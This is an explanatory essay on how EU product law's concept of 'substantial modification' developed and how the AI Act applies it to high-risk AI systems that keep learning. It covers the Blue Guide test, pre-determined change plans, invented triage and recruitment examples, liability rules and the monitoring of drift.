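# Substantial modification under EU product law and AI systems that keep learning

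## How EU product law came to treat a changed product as a new one

In European Union product law, a substantial modification is a change to a product already on the market that is big enough for the law to treat the result as a new product. Whoever makes the change must then show, as the original manufacturer did, that the product meets the legal requirements. The idea developed around machines, toys and electrical goods. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, extends it to high-risk AI systems, some of which keep learning after sale. High-risk systems are those that form part of a regulated product or have a use the Act lists as sensitive.

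### Assessment before sale

The older rules follow a common model, the New Legislative Framework (NLF), which the EU adopted in 2008. Ashton's *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes its two parts. One is a decision containing standard provisions that lawmakers reuse in the act for each kind of product. The other is a regulation on accreditation, the public control of the organisations that test and certify products.

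Each product act sets broad "essential requirements", for example that a machine must not crush its operator's hand or that a toy must not choke a child. European standards bodies write the technical detail into harmonised standards at the Commission's request. If a manufacturer follows the relevant standard, the product is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

Before selling a product, the manufacturer identifies its hazards, designs against them, tests the result and collects the evidence in a file called the technical documentation. The conformity assessment is the procedure that shows the product meets the requirements. The manufacturer carries it out alone for many products, but for riskier ones the relevant act requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, which might examine a specimen of the product or audit the factory's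 quality system. The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product complies, as the Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025) explains. Shoppers could easily mistake it for an official seal of approval.

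Nearly all of this happens before "placing on the market", which is the first time someone supplies the individual product in the EU. "Making available" is the wider term for any supply in the course of business, and "putting into service" means first use by the end user. The Commission's 2022 evaluation of the NLF identified this focus on first sale as a weakness. As Ashton reports, a repaired or recycled product might need its compliance reassessed, and the framework has few procedures for that.

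So the evidence in the file describes the product as it left the factory. If somebody rebuilds the product five years later, the declaration of conformity no longer matches it. Requiring a new assessment after every change would make repair far too expensive, but with no requirement at all, a company could assess a harmless version and sell customers a dangerous upgrade a week later. EU law uses the concept of substantial modification to decide which changes require a new assessment.

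### The Blue Guide test

The 2008 decision's only rule on the subject was that an importer or distributor who modifies a product in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The European Commission's guidance, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022*, published in the EU's Official Journal on 29 June 2022, provides the fuller test. The guide is not binding, but according to the law firm Cooley, the market surveillance authorities that enforce product rules rely on it heavily.

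Cooley sets out the 2022 test as three conditions, all of which a changed product must meet before it counts as new:

1. The change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. Judged by the EU product rules that apply to it, the product now poses a different kind of hazard or a greater risk than before.
3. Someone makes the product available, or puts it into service where the relevant act also covers putting into service.

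A modification must meet both conditions to be substantial. One that makes a product faster but no more dangerous fails the second, so the law does not treat the product as new.

Under the first condition, the original manufacturer can make a change after sale without repeating the assessment if they planned for it and addressed its risks in the initial assessment. The AI Act's exception for planned learning builds on the same idea.

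The Commission first published the Guide in 2000 and updated it in 2014 and 2016, before the 2022 edition. From the start, it held that important changes to performance, purpose or type could turn a used product into a new one. White & Case observes in *Revised EU “Blue Guide” on product rules zooms in on e-commerce* that the 2022 edition still relies heavily on earlier editions but fills gaps on software and on modified or repaired products. In a change that went against industry, the Commission deleted the 2016 edition's statement that replacing a defective unit with an identical one did not create a new product. Cooley concludes that replacement units will arguably have to comply with the law in force on the day of replacement.

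The new section on software applies the same three conditions to updates that change a product's "original intended functions, type or performance". It also requires the manufacturer of the finished product to foresee, before sale, the risks of the software inside it. Cooley notes that these include safety-related cyber risks and the risks of a device losing its connection. This duty affects how the conditions apply to updates, because the more future changes to the software a manufacturer has considered in advance, the fewer can later count as unforeseen.

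Noerr's *EU’s new Blue Guide* argues that the Guide is of limited use where it repeats the legislation, and that elsewhere the Commission expands legal definitions beyond their wording in the name of interpretation. The criticism has some force on modification, because the 2008 rule concerned importers and distributors, while the Guide's test applies to anyone who changes a product.

### An electric hoist

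Suppose a workshop owns an electric hoist that its manufacturer designed to lift crates of up to 500 kilograms. The motor burns out, and because that model is no longer made, a repairer fits its successor, which runs more smoothly and lifts a little faster. The hoist's performance has changed, but it is not a new product. CMS's *2022 Blue Guide the updated EU product rules* cites this kind of case. If a spare part performs better because technology has advanced, and the product stays within the use and range of performance its designers intended, the Guide classes the work as maintenance, which falls outside the product rules.

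The workshop's owner now bolts a platform to the hook and uses the hoist to lift people, instead of goods, to an upper floor. The original risk assessment did not cover this change of purpose. The hazard has also changed, because a brake failure can now kill someone rather than just smash a crate. Machinery law covers putting into service as well as sale, so the hoist meets the third condition when it first carries a person, even though the owner has not sold it. The hoist is therefore a new product, because it meets all three conditions.

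The owner is now in the position of a manufacturer and must, as CMS sets out, prepare technical documentation, draw up a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. The product must also carry the owner's name and contact address. The assessment procedure may also change. EU law has long placed equipment that lifts people more than three metres in a stricter class than an ordinary goods hoist, so the owner may need a notified body even though the original manufacturer did not.

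Under the Guide, the modifier need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, provided that the original test reports are available. For example, if the platform does not affect the motor's electrical insulation, the original insulation test remains valid. But the modifier must show which parts of the file the change has not affected. This is fairly easy with a hoist, where one can identify which parts changed and which did not.

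The Guide also treats a software update as maintenance if it does not alter the product in a way that may affect compliance. An update that corrects the time display on the hoist's control panel is maintenance. An update that raises the permitted load to 800 kilograms changes the hoist's performance and risk, so the updated hoist is a new product unless the manufacturer had assessed it for that load from the start.

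### From guidance to binding law

Since 2023 the EU's legislators have written the idea into one regulation after another. They have not written it the same way twice.

The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, which covers consumer goods, is the closest to the Blue Guide. A modification, "by physical or digital means", is substantial if it affects the product's safety, was not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the risk. The Regulation excludes modifications that consumers make themselves, or have someone else make, for their own use.

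Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is narrower. The change must again be one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The new hazard or increased risk must also require either guards or protective devices that involve changing the machine's existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. If a modified machine gains an exposed belt and a plain metal cover is enough to make it safe, the modification is not substantial. The passenger hoist would very probably still qualify, since lifting people safely takes more than a cover. This test is more practical than the Blue Guide's because an engineer can apply it by looking at what the fix involves, but it is hard to transfer to products that have no guards and no risk of falling over.

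The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847), which sets security requirements for hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, defines substantial modification differently. Under Article 3(30), a change made after the product reaches the market is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the product was assessed. A change of purpose is therefore enough even if the risk stays the same, whereas the Blue Guide requires all its conditions to be met. The definition also has no exemption for foreseen changes. A version of one appears only in the preamble, which explains the articles but is not binding. Under the preamble, a software update that changes the product's purpose is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee the change in the initial risk assessment. The AI Act's definition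 is closer to this one than to the machinery definition, though it keeps the condition about unplanned changes in the binding text.

The preamble to this Act gives examples of which updates count as substantial modifications. A security update that reduces risk and leaves the intended purpose unchanged does not count, and neither, as a rule, does a minor change such as a new language or new icons in the user interface. Adding an input element to an application, such as a field where users can enter data, does count. Attackers can also enter data there, so the manufacturer now has to make sure that the application checks it, and new features in general give attackers more places to try. Exempting such security updates makes practical sense, because if every patch triggered a new conformity assessment, manufacturers would have a reason to delay patches, and users would be less safe.

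That still leaves many updates in the middle. On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the Act. Its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* lists substantial modification among the questions businesses asked most. The guidance contains flowcharts and 67 examples across all its topics. Like the Blue Guide, it is not binding. Companies have reason to want an answer before 11 December 2027, when the Act's main obligations begin to apply. Products already on the market by then are exempt from most of those obligations unless they are substantially modified, so a single update can decide whether most of the Act applies to older software.

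### The search for one definition

DIGITALEUROPE's *The Download* (2024) lists substantial modification among the concepts that need harmonising, and calls it "inconsistently defined" across the AI Act and the three regulations above. DIGITALEUROPE is the technology industry's European association and represents companies that have to comply, so it has an interest in simpler rules, but the legal texts support its claim that the definitions are inconsistent. A connected industrial robot with AI-based safety functions could fall under several of these laws, and the same update could be a substantial modification under one and routine under another.

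Parliament took up the complaint from the perspective of repairers and sellers of second-hand goods. In a resolution of 21 October 2025, passed by 505 votes to 62 with 47 abstentions, members called for one clear, harmonised definition that would separate substantial modification from routine repair and maintenance and could serve as the basis for product-specific laws. The European Parliament's *A new legislative framework for products* (2025), the official summary of the resolution, also records a call for a standard procedure for deciding whether a modification is substantial. Members worried that refurbishers and repairers might be mistakenly classed as manufacturers and exposed to penalties.

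The Commission largely agreed. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* acknowledges that the boundary between refurbishment and substantial modification is often unclear, and promises to address this when the Commission revises the NLF. The reply also illustrates the difficulty, because it restates the test as a change to performance, purpose or type that the initial risk assessment did not foresee, but leaves out the Blue Guide's second condition, on hazard and risk. Applied literally, this version of the test would treat more products as new than the Guide does.

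The revision is part of a package called the European Product Act, which also includes reforms of market surveillance and standard-setting. Interest groups have already tried to influence the revision's rules on changed products. Ashton reports that the Environmental Coalition on Standards wants used goods with a CE marking to keep the original product's presumption of conformity, so that any new assessment would cover only the refurbishment work.

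The Commission first planned to present its proposals in the third quarter of 2026. Kroet (2026), in *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*, reported on 10 September that a draft was in circulation and that release was set for 6 October. The press accounts of that draft are mostly about cheap imports. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) highlighted liability for online marketplaces, a new market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement. Tanti (2026), in *Online shopping shake-up*, adds a digital product passport, an electronic record of a product's identity and compliance, but does not mention modified products. This omission is weak evidence about the draft, because the press would be unlikely to report a definition of substantial modification alongside a fee on parcels. A proposal released in October would still need the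 approval of Parliament and the member states. As of December 2026, the separate definitions therefore remain in place, and the Blue Guide's test applies to products whose own legislation has no definition.

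## How the AI Act adopted the concept and made an exception for planned learning

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, already contained a rule on substantial modification and an exception for systems that keep learning. A change after market entry was substantial if it affected the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or altered the intended purpose for which the system had been assessed. After such a change, the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, needed a new conformity assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning were exempt if the provider had fixed them in advance. Other planned changes were not exempt, so a company gained nothing by describing version 2 in its original file.

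### What the legislators changed

The exception for planned changes came from Parliament, whose draft included the words "not foreseen or planned", as shown in a table comparing the rival drafts that the Council of the EU (2023) circulated during the negotiations. Parliament tied these words to the provider's initial risk assessment, as the Blue Guide does. The negotiators kept the words but tied them to the initial conformity assessment instead. This is a stricter test, because a provider can list a future update in a risk assessment without showing that the updated system would meet the rules on data quality, logging or human oversight.

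Parliament also wanted the definition to cover "a series of modifications", which would have included individually small changes, but the negotiators dropped this. The Council, which represents the national governments, wanted the learning exception inside the definition, but the exception ended up in Article 43(4), the provision on reassessment, where the Commission had first put it.

A third attempt concerned the threshold for reassessment. In its June 2023 amendments, the European Parliament rewrote the preamble so that an unplanned change would lead to reassessment if it might "create a new unacceptable risk and significantly affect" compliance. It also tried to exempt security updates, on the circular condition that "they do not amount to a substantial modification". The final preamble contains neither passage.

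The definition of substantial modification and Article 43(4) have not changed since. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 and 2028 and rewrote other parts of Article 43. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no changes to either provision.

### The definition in Article 3(23)

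A substantial modification is now a change to an AI system, after it enters the market, that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

The relevant requirements, set out in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, cover risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A change can therefore be substantial even if nobody touches the model. If a supplier removes the screen on which a nurse confirms or rejects the system's advice, the model is unchanged, but the evidence on human oversight is out of date. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) sorts changes by their legal effect and lists altered oversight workflows and revised instructions alongside shifts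 in accuracy.

"Intended purpose" is also wide. Under Article 3(12) it includes the specific context and conditions of use, and the provider's advertising counts as evidence of it along with the instructions and the technical documentation. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer with a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis. Schnurr considers this likely to be substantial. If the department merely extends the ranking to every job the company advertises, the answer is much less clear. Schnurr would presume that a move from one of the Act's listed high-risk uses to another is substantial, and asks for guidance on expansion within a single listed use. (Apple, Booking.com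 and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, and all three would benefit from a high threshold.)

The burden of the new assessment depends on the system. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself. For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the legislation covering the product, which may involve a notified body.

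### Does planning excuse a change of purpose?

A grammatical error in Article 3(23) makes the definition ambiguous. In the 2021 draft, a change was substantial if it "affects" compliance "or results in" a new purpose. Parliament changed the first half to "as a result of which the compliance … is affected" but left the second half alone, so "or results in" no longer has a proper subject. The condition about planning can therefore be read as applying to both kinds of change, or only to changes that affect compliance.

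Schnurr applies the exception for planned changes both to changes that affect compliance and to changes of the assessed purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley do the same in their main text, but their table classifies any change of the assessed purpose as substantial and mentions planning only for changes that affect compliance. Recital 128 in the preamble is weak evidence for this stricter reading. It calls for a new assessment whenever the purpose changes, but it also leaves out planning for changes that affect compliance, where the binding text plainly includes it.

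In most cases the choice of reading makes no difference. A provider that assessed its system for adults and children, but released it for adults first, stays within the assessed purpose when it adds children. A change that appears only in a sales roadmap was not "planned in the initial conformity assessment" on any reading. The difficult case is where the assessment set out exactly how the provider would later extend the system, with tests and pass marks, but the provider had no results yet. Under Schnurr's reading, that extension could be exempt. This reading is probably the better one, since the Blue Guide also treats changes of purpose and performance alike and exempts both if they were foreseen. A cautious provider would still not rely on it until a court or the Commission has settled the point.

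### Does an improvement "affect" compliance?

The Blue Guide refers to a new hazard or a greater risk, whereas Article 3(23) refers only to compliance being "affected", without specifying whether for better or worse. Schnurr calls the definition "direction-neutral", but is discussing a different case, in which a change takes a system out of the high-risk category.

The most workable meaning of "affected" is that the evidence in the file no longer demonstrates compliance. The word can hardly mean "lost", because providers would then need a new assessment only for systems they already knew to be unlawful, or "altered by any amount", because every round of training shifts a model's accuracy a little. On the first reading, an improvement is harmless in itself, but the provider has to check what else changed. For example, a larger model may make fewer errors but produce scores that staff can no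 longer interpret, and the old evidence on transparency would then no longer demonstrate compliance.

Schnurr suggests criteria for future guidance that fit this meaning: new functions that bring new or greater risks, and significant effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. Which effects count depends largely on the word "significant", a qualification that Parliament failed to get into the preamble.

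### Where the Act departs from the Blue Guide

The Act drops two of the Blue Guide's three conditions, although its preamble presents the rule as a continuation of ordinary product law. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, it has no separate condition on hazard or risk, so an unplanned change of purpose is enough. It also doesn't require the system to be supplied again. Under Article 43(4), reassessment is due even if the modified system "continues to be used by the current deployer", meaning the organisation that already has it. Otherwise, a provider might argue that it had placed nothing new on the market, since most software updates go to existing customers.

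The preamble also names technical changes, which the Guide's conditions do not. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that "may affect" compliance. Read strictly, this would make a routine server upgrade a substantial modification. Ferrario and Hatherley's table instead treats upgrades to operating systems and software libraries as substantial or not depending on their impact. That fits the binding text better, because Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected" and a recital cannot lower that threshold. A provider therefore has reason to test after such an upgrade and keep the results.

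### The exception for planned learning

Article 43(4), read with Recital 128, removes a change from the definition on four conditions:

1. The system continues to learn after market entry, which Recital 128 describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".
2. The provider fixed the changes in advance, both those to the system and those to its performance.
3. The initial conformity assessment covered those changes.
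4. The technical documentation describes them under Annex IV, point 2(f), together with the technical measures that keep the system compliant as it changes.

A provider can specify in advance which data a system will learn from, how often it will learn, which tests will follow, and how far performance may move, even though nobody can predict the model's parameters after a year of training on new data. Ferrario and Hatherley describe an "envelope" of assessed changes. Schnurr likewise concludes that learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks.

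The exemption covers particular changes, not learning systems as a whole. It does not apply to a system whose learning was not planned. Such a system is in a worse position than a static one, because it can move away from its assessed condition without anybody deciding to release an update.

Schnurr points out that providers can choose the scope of the first assessment strategically, and that a broad scope saves reassessments later. A provider might therefore want to declare very wide limits. It would then need evidence that the system would comply at the worst point of the declared range, as well as on the day of sale. Where the provider assesses itself, though, no outsider checks that evidence before the system goes on sale.

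The case for an exception is strongest in medicine, where a strict rule can keep an obsolete model in use. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes how image-reading models deteriorate as scanners and patients change, while the cost and delay of re-approval discourage manufacturers from updating them. In July 2023, only seven of 35 European notified bodies in one survey offered an audit within a year.

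### What the exception adds

In the 2021 proposal, the exception was the only way to plan a change without it counting as a substantial modification. Parliament's wording later excluded from the definition every change foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment. This made the exception for learning systems largely redundant, but the legislators kept it.

The special rule for learning systems still has some effect because it sets out what adequate planning requires, including limits on performance and an entry in a specified part of the file. A provider that meets those conditions has a firm answer if an authority challenges an update. The special rule arguably also displaces the general one, though the text does not settle this. If it does, a learning system has to meet all the special rule's conditions, and the provider cannot rely on a looser claim that it foresaw the change.

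Many AI products do not learn in use. Instead, their providers train, test and release a new version every quarter, for example. Recital 128's phrase about automatic adaptation does not fit these releases well, although Ferrario and Hatherley include "periodic retraining" under the exception. The provider can more safely rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes releases planned in the initial conformity assessment, whether or not the system learns. The Act does not prescribe how detailed the plan must be, but a provider would be wise to write it to the standard of point 2(f).

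### An invented example: a triage model

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that flags emergency patients who need urgent care. This example is invented, but the Act does list emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The model's stated purpose covers only adults. Each month the system retrains itself on the hospital's recent cases and runs a fixed test on 1,000 urgent patients, of whom 200 are aged 18 to 39, 300 are 40 to 64, and 500 are 65 or over.

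The company declared two limits in its initial assessment. The model must flag at least 90 per cent of urgent patients overall and at least 87 per cent in each age group.

| Version | 18–39 | 40–64 | 65 and over | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At sale | 90% | 92% | 91% | 91.1% |
| March update | 89% | 93% | 92% | 91.7% |
| August update | 84% | 94% | 95% | 92.5% |

The March update performs slightly worse for the youngest group but stays within both limits, so it falls under the exception and needs no new assessment. Staff may still notice that some patients get a different result from the one they would have had in February. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot tell why the same input gives a new output, and they argue that providers should disclose some legally permitted changes. An update can also cause problems in other software. In Schnurr's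 example, an update under a pre-declared plan makes a hospital's surgical risk model more accurate but worsens a ward alarm that relies on its scores. Patients on the ward are then less safe, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

The August version has the best overall result so far, but it breaks the rules because it misses 32 of the 200 urgent patients under 40, compared with 20 at sale. If the system tests the new version first and rejects it, the hospital keeps the July model and the legal position stays the same. If the new version goes live, the exception no longer covers the change. Strictly, the company must then assess whether the change meets the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23). It very probably does, because the company's own assessment treated 87 per cent as the minimum for compliance. The gain among older patients does not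 offset the loss among younger ones unless the plan allowed for such a trade-off. González and colleagues want manufacturers to decide this before approval, including what happens when a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. They note that neither the AI Act nor the American rules define what counts as an improvement or a deterioration.

Next, the company offers the model for children, and in tests it flags 93 per cent of urgent cases among them. Despite this score, the company needs a new assessment, because it assessed the system for adults and use with children is a new purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley name a change of target population as a typical example. González and colleagues are more lenient and count adding a new patient group among the slight adaptations that a plan may cover. Their view could apply here if the original assessment had included the extension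 to children, but it did not.

### Change plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan. It published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe the framework, a manufacturer specifies the changes it expects to make to the model and how it will make and control them. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and updates that follow the plan need no further approval.

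The company with the triage model could use much the same document in the United States and the EU, although the rules differ. The American plan covers only medical devices, but it applies both to automatic learning and to updates that engineers release by hand. The European exception covers high-risk AI in every sector, and for many uses no authority sees the plan before the system is sold.

It is uncertain whether the FDA's idea led to the AI Act's exception. The FDA floated the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, two years before the Commission's proposal, so the EU may have borrowed it. González and colleagues write that the two regimes "follow the same concept", which means that they are similar, not that one came from the other. Recital 128 attributes the general rule to EU product law but gives no source for the exception.

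### Learning and liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) appears to take the opposite approach. It governs compensation for people harmed by defective products, now expressly including software, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its preamble refers to a substantial modification made "due to the continuous learning of an AI system" and treats the product as newly supplied when that modification is made. An injured person's right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, but a substantial modification restarts that period.

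The Directive conflicts with the AI Act less than it seems to, because it applies the threshold in product safety law where there is one, and a test close to the Blue Guide's only where there is none. For a high-risk system, learning within the assessed limits should therefore not count as a substantial modification under either law, while the August update would count under both.

The larger difference is that planning a change does not make the manufacturer immune from claims. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from software under its control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A patient whom the March version wrongly sent to the waiting room could still sue the company, even though that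 update needed no new assessment.

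## How the rule applies to retraining, new versions and gradual drift

No provider has yet had to apply the AI Act's test for substantial modification to a live system. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment (a 16-month delay) and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (a 12-month delay). Until then, the evidence on how the test works comes from hypothetical cases, legal argument and a few experiments.

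### Systems already on the market

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to its type comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. (Under the 2024 text, systems meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even if they did not change.) The Act's preamble equates a significant change, in substance, with a substantial modification. The definition of substantial modification is hard to apply to older systems because it depends on what the provider foresaw in the initial conformity assessment, which these systems never had.

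Suppose a vendor has sold a CV-ranking tool since 2025 and retrains it every spring. If the spring 2028 version rates older applicants noticeably worse, the vendor has no assessment showing that it planned for that change. It makes sense to compare the new version with the tool as it stood on 1 December 2027, so a vendor that wants to stay exempt should test the tool shortly before the rules apply and keep the results. The rule also gives vendors a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when an update would improve it.

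### Guidance so far

The Commission's list of planned documents, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, Schnurr described them as forthcoming. In November, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues still wrote in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) that the Act gives providers limited operational guidance. Providers therefore seem to be working from the Act, draft standards and commentary.

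Medical AI is also subject to a second set of rules on changes. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, two bodies of national representatives, issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, which treats the AI Act and the medical device regulations as applying at the same time. Under device law, a manufacturer whose device has a notified body's certificate needs that body's approval for a change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, has no counterpart to the AI Act's exception for pre-determined changes. An update planned in advance could therefore avoid a new assessment under the AI Act and still need approval under device law.

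The Omnibus may reduce this overlap. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows a new Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit certain AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements. If it removes a requirement for some devices, a change relevant only to that requirement arguably can no longer "affect compliance".

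Schnurr wants the Commission to write its guidelines for engineers as well as lawyers, with lists of changes that do and do not count. The paper sorts changes by where they occur:

- the model, for example through fine-tuning or a new type of input
- the surrounding system, for example through new tools or revised instructions to the model
- the safeguards, such as output filters and safety thresholds
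- the organisation, for example when responsibility for monitoring moves from provider to deployer

These categories are a useful checklist, but they do little to define the threshold, since the same category can include both trivial and dangerous changes. For the threshold, Schnurr points to existing guidance on medical device software, which combines examples with a flowchart. This guidance covers older devices that lose their transitional treatment after a significant change, so it may be an even better model for AI systems already on the market.

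### Four changes to a recruitment system

Schnurr also describes four milder variants of the example of a retailer with a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The paper leaves most of them unresolved. Its corporate supporters would benefit from a high threshold for substantial modification.

In one variant, the retailer uses the system for every job it advertises. But the provider assessed the system against a competency profile for entry-level roles, and evidence that it ranks shelf-stackers fairly does little to show how it ranks accountants. This change looks substantial unless the original assessment covered other jobs.

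Another variant is routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance across demographic groups. Declared limits for each group, as in the triage example, would determine whether a new assessment is needed. Without them, someone has to decide after retraining whether a two-point fall for one group "affects" compliance, and that person usually wants to release the update.

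In the third variant, the personnel department changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off using controls the vendor supplied, with no new code or data. A lower cut-off sends more applicants to a human reader, which may be harmless, but doubling the weight on uninterrupted employment could disadvantage parents. Whether the vendor foresaw the change depends on which settings it tested. The vendor could avoid most of this difficulty by limiting the controls to the range its assessment covered.

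The hardest case is when a vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. As with other releases that engineers make by hand, the vendor has to show that it planned the change in its initial assessment. It cannot have tested a model that did not yet exist. It could have specified tests that any replacement must pass, but even a long list may miss a weakness peculiar to the new model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, write that companies building on someone else's model struggle to get the technical information they need to demonstrate compliance. A vendor may therefore know too little about the replacement to say what has changed.

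The vendor might want to try the new model on some live job applications first. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that a trial inside an existing service could count either as development of the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If the trial version decides who gets an interview, it seems closer to deployment. Article 60 allows testing of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, with a registered plan, informed consent and official oversight.

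### A planned update that harms another system

Schnurr's hospital example involves four systems from four vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery. System B uses that estimate when recommending anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward, with a more sensitive alarm for those System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds.

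In the planned update, System A's vendor recalibrates the system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A patient it previously rated high-risk might now be rated medium-risk. The new rating may be correct, but System C's vendor chose its alarm settings to suit the old ratings. The ward alarm would therefore sound later for this patient, even though nobody has changed System C.

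The definition of substantial modification doesn't capture this because it covers only one system at a time, but other duties partly fill the gap. Article 72 requires monitoring after sale to include interaction with other AI systems where relevant, so System C's vendor should be looking for the problem. But as Schnurr observes, the Act gives little guidance on how companies should tell each other about modifications. The practical answer is for System C's vendor to state which version of System A it tested with, and for the hospital to hold back updates until the vendor has checked them.

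### Small updates that add up

The recruitment vendor might compare each monthly release with the previous one and accept a fall of up to one percentage point in the share of qualified candidates shortlisted from any group. If the system shortlists 80 per cent of qualified women at the initial assessment and then loses 0.8 points in each of the next seven releases, every release passes even though the share has fallen to 74.4 per cent.

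Parliament's rejected wording on "a series of modifications" would have dealt with this expressly. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates together amounts to a substantial modification, and adds that regulators should weigh the benefit against the extra compliance burden. The check would be expensive if it required a new study of how recruiters respond to the system's scores, but running the original test set again costs little. The definition also supports a simpler approach. Because it refers to the *initial* conformity assessment, a provider should compare each release with the assessed version as well as with last month's. In the example, that comparison would reveal the problem at the second release, when the fall reaches 1.6 points.

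In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, the philosopher Ferrario (2026) asks when a system is still the same system after many updates. In the main example, a respiratory outbreak changes the mix of patients in an emergency department. The provider retrains its triage model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce age disparities, and introduces explanations of the form "this patient would have had high priority if ten years older". The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but clinicians find the explanations have become useless for talking to families.

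Under Ferrario's criteria, a system remains the same system if it keeps its function, the set of requirements that define its proper working, and its level of performance against them. The new constraints and explanations alter the requirements, so this triage system has become a different one unless the provider planned the changes in advance. This result is plausible and shows why stable accuracy is not enough. As a reading of the law, however, the criteria are too strict. They require the same level of performance, so a clear improvement would also produce a new system, whereas under Article 3(23) the question is whether the change affects compliance.

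Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test for when two copies of a system count as the same. The triage provider has sold licences to twelve institutions. If each copy learns from local patients, the twelve copies may soon be different models, and good results at one hospital will be weak evidence of how the system performs at the other eleven.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose dividing performance into a few levels and escalating when a system moves from one to another. In their simplest illustration, the boundaries are accuracies of 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.98 to 0.91 leaves the system at the top level, while a fall to 0.89 triggers a response. They argue that this avoids constant reassessment over small fluctuations, but a system hovering around 0.9 would still keep crossing the boundary. To prevent this, a provider could require two bad months in a row before acting. A long decline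 within one level would trigger no response, so Ferrario and Hatherley want a separate threshold at which the provider tells users about the change.

### Drift without an update

Engineers often use "drift" for a change in the data that a system receives. A frozen model that learned from last year's patients may do badly with this year's, even though its parameters are the same. This is not a substantial modification, because the system has not changed. The provider must still monitor the system and correct faults, including a fall in accuracy below the required level. Retraining the model to correct the fault does change the system, and may need a new assessment if it was not planned in advance.

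AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with external tools, are a harder case because many of them store notes about past tasks and consult them later, so their behaviour can shift without an update or retraining. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) accept that choosing tools from a documented list or looking up documents is not a modification, provided that the initial assessment covered it. They are much more doubtful about an agent whose memory gradually changes how it operates, or which combines its tools to do things the provider never documented.

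Nannini and colleagues base their argument on the definition in Article 3(23), but it applies at least as strongly to the exception in Article 43(4), because a provider can hardly claim to have pre-determined changes that it cannot describe. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This conclusion does not cover agents whose drift can be traced. They recommend that providers take regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and operating rules, measure its behaviour against the assessed baseline, and investigate when the difference passes a set threshold. An agent with such controls might comply, although they also say that adequate methods for evaluating drift among several interacting agents do not yet exist.

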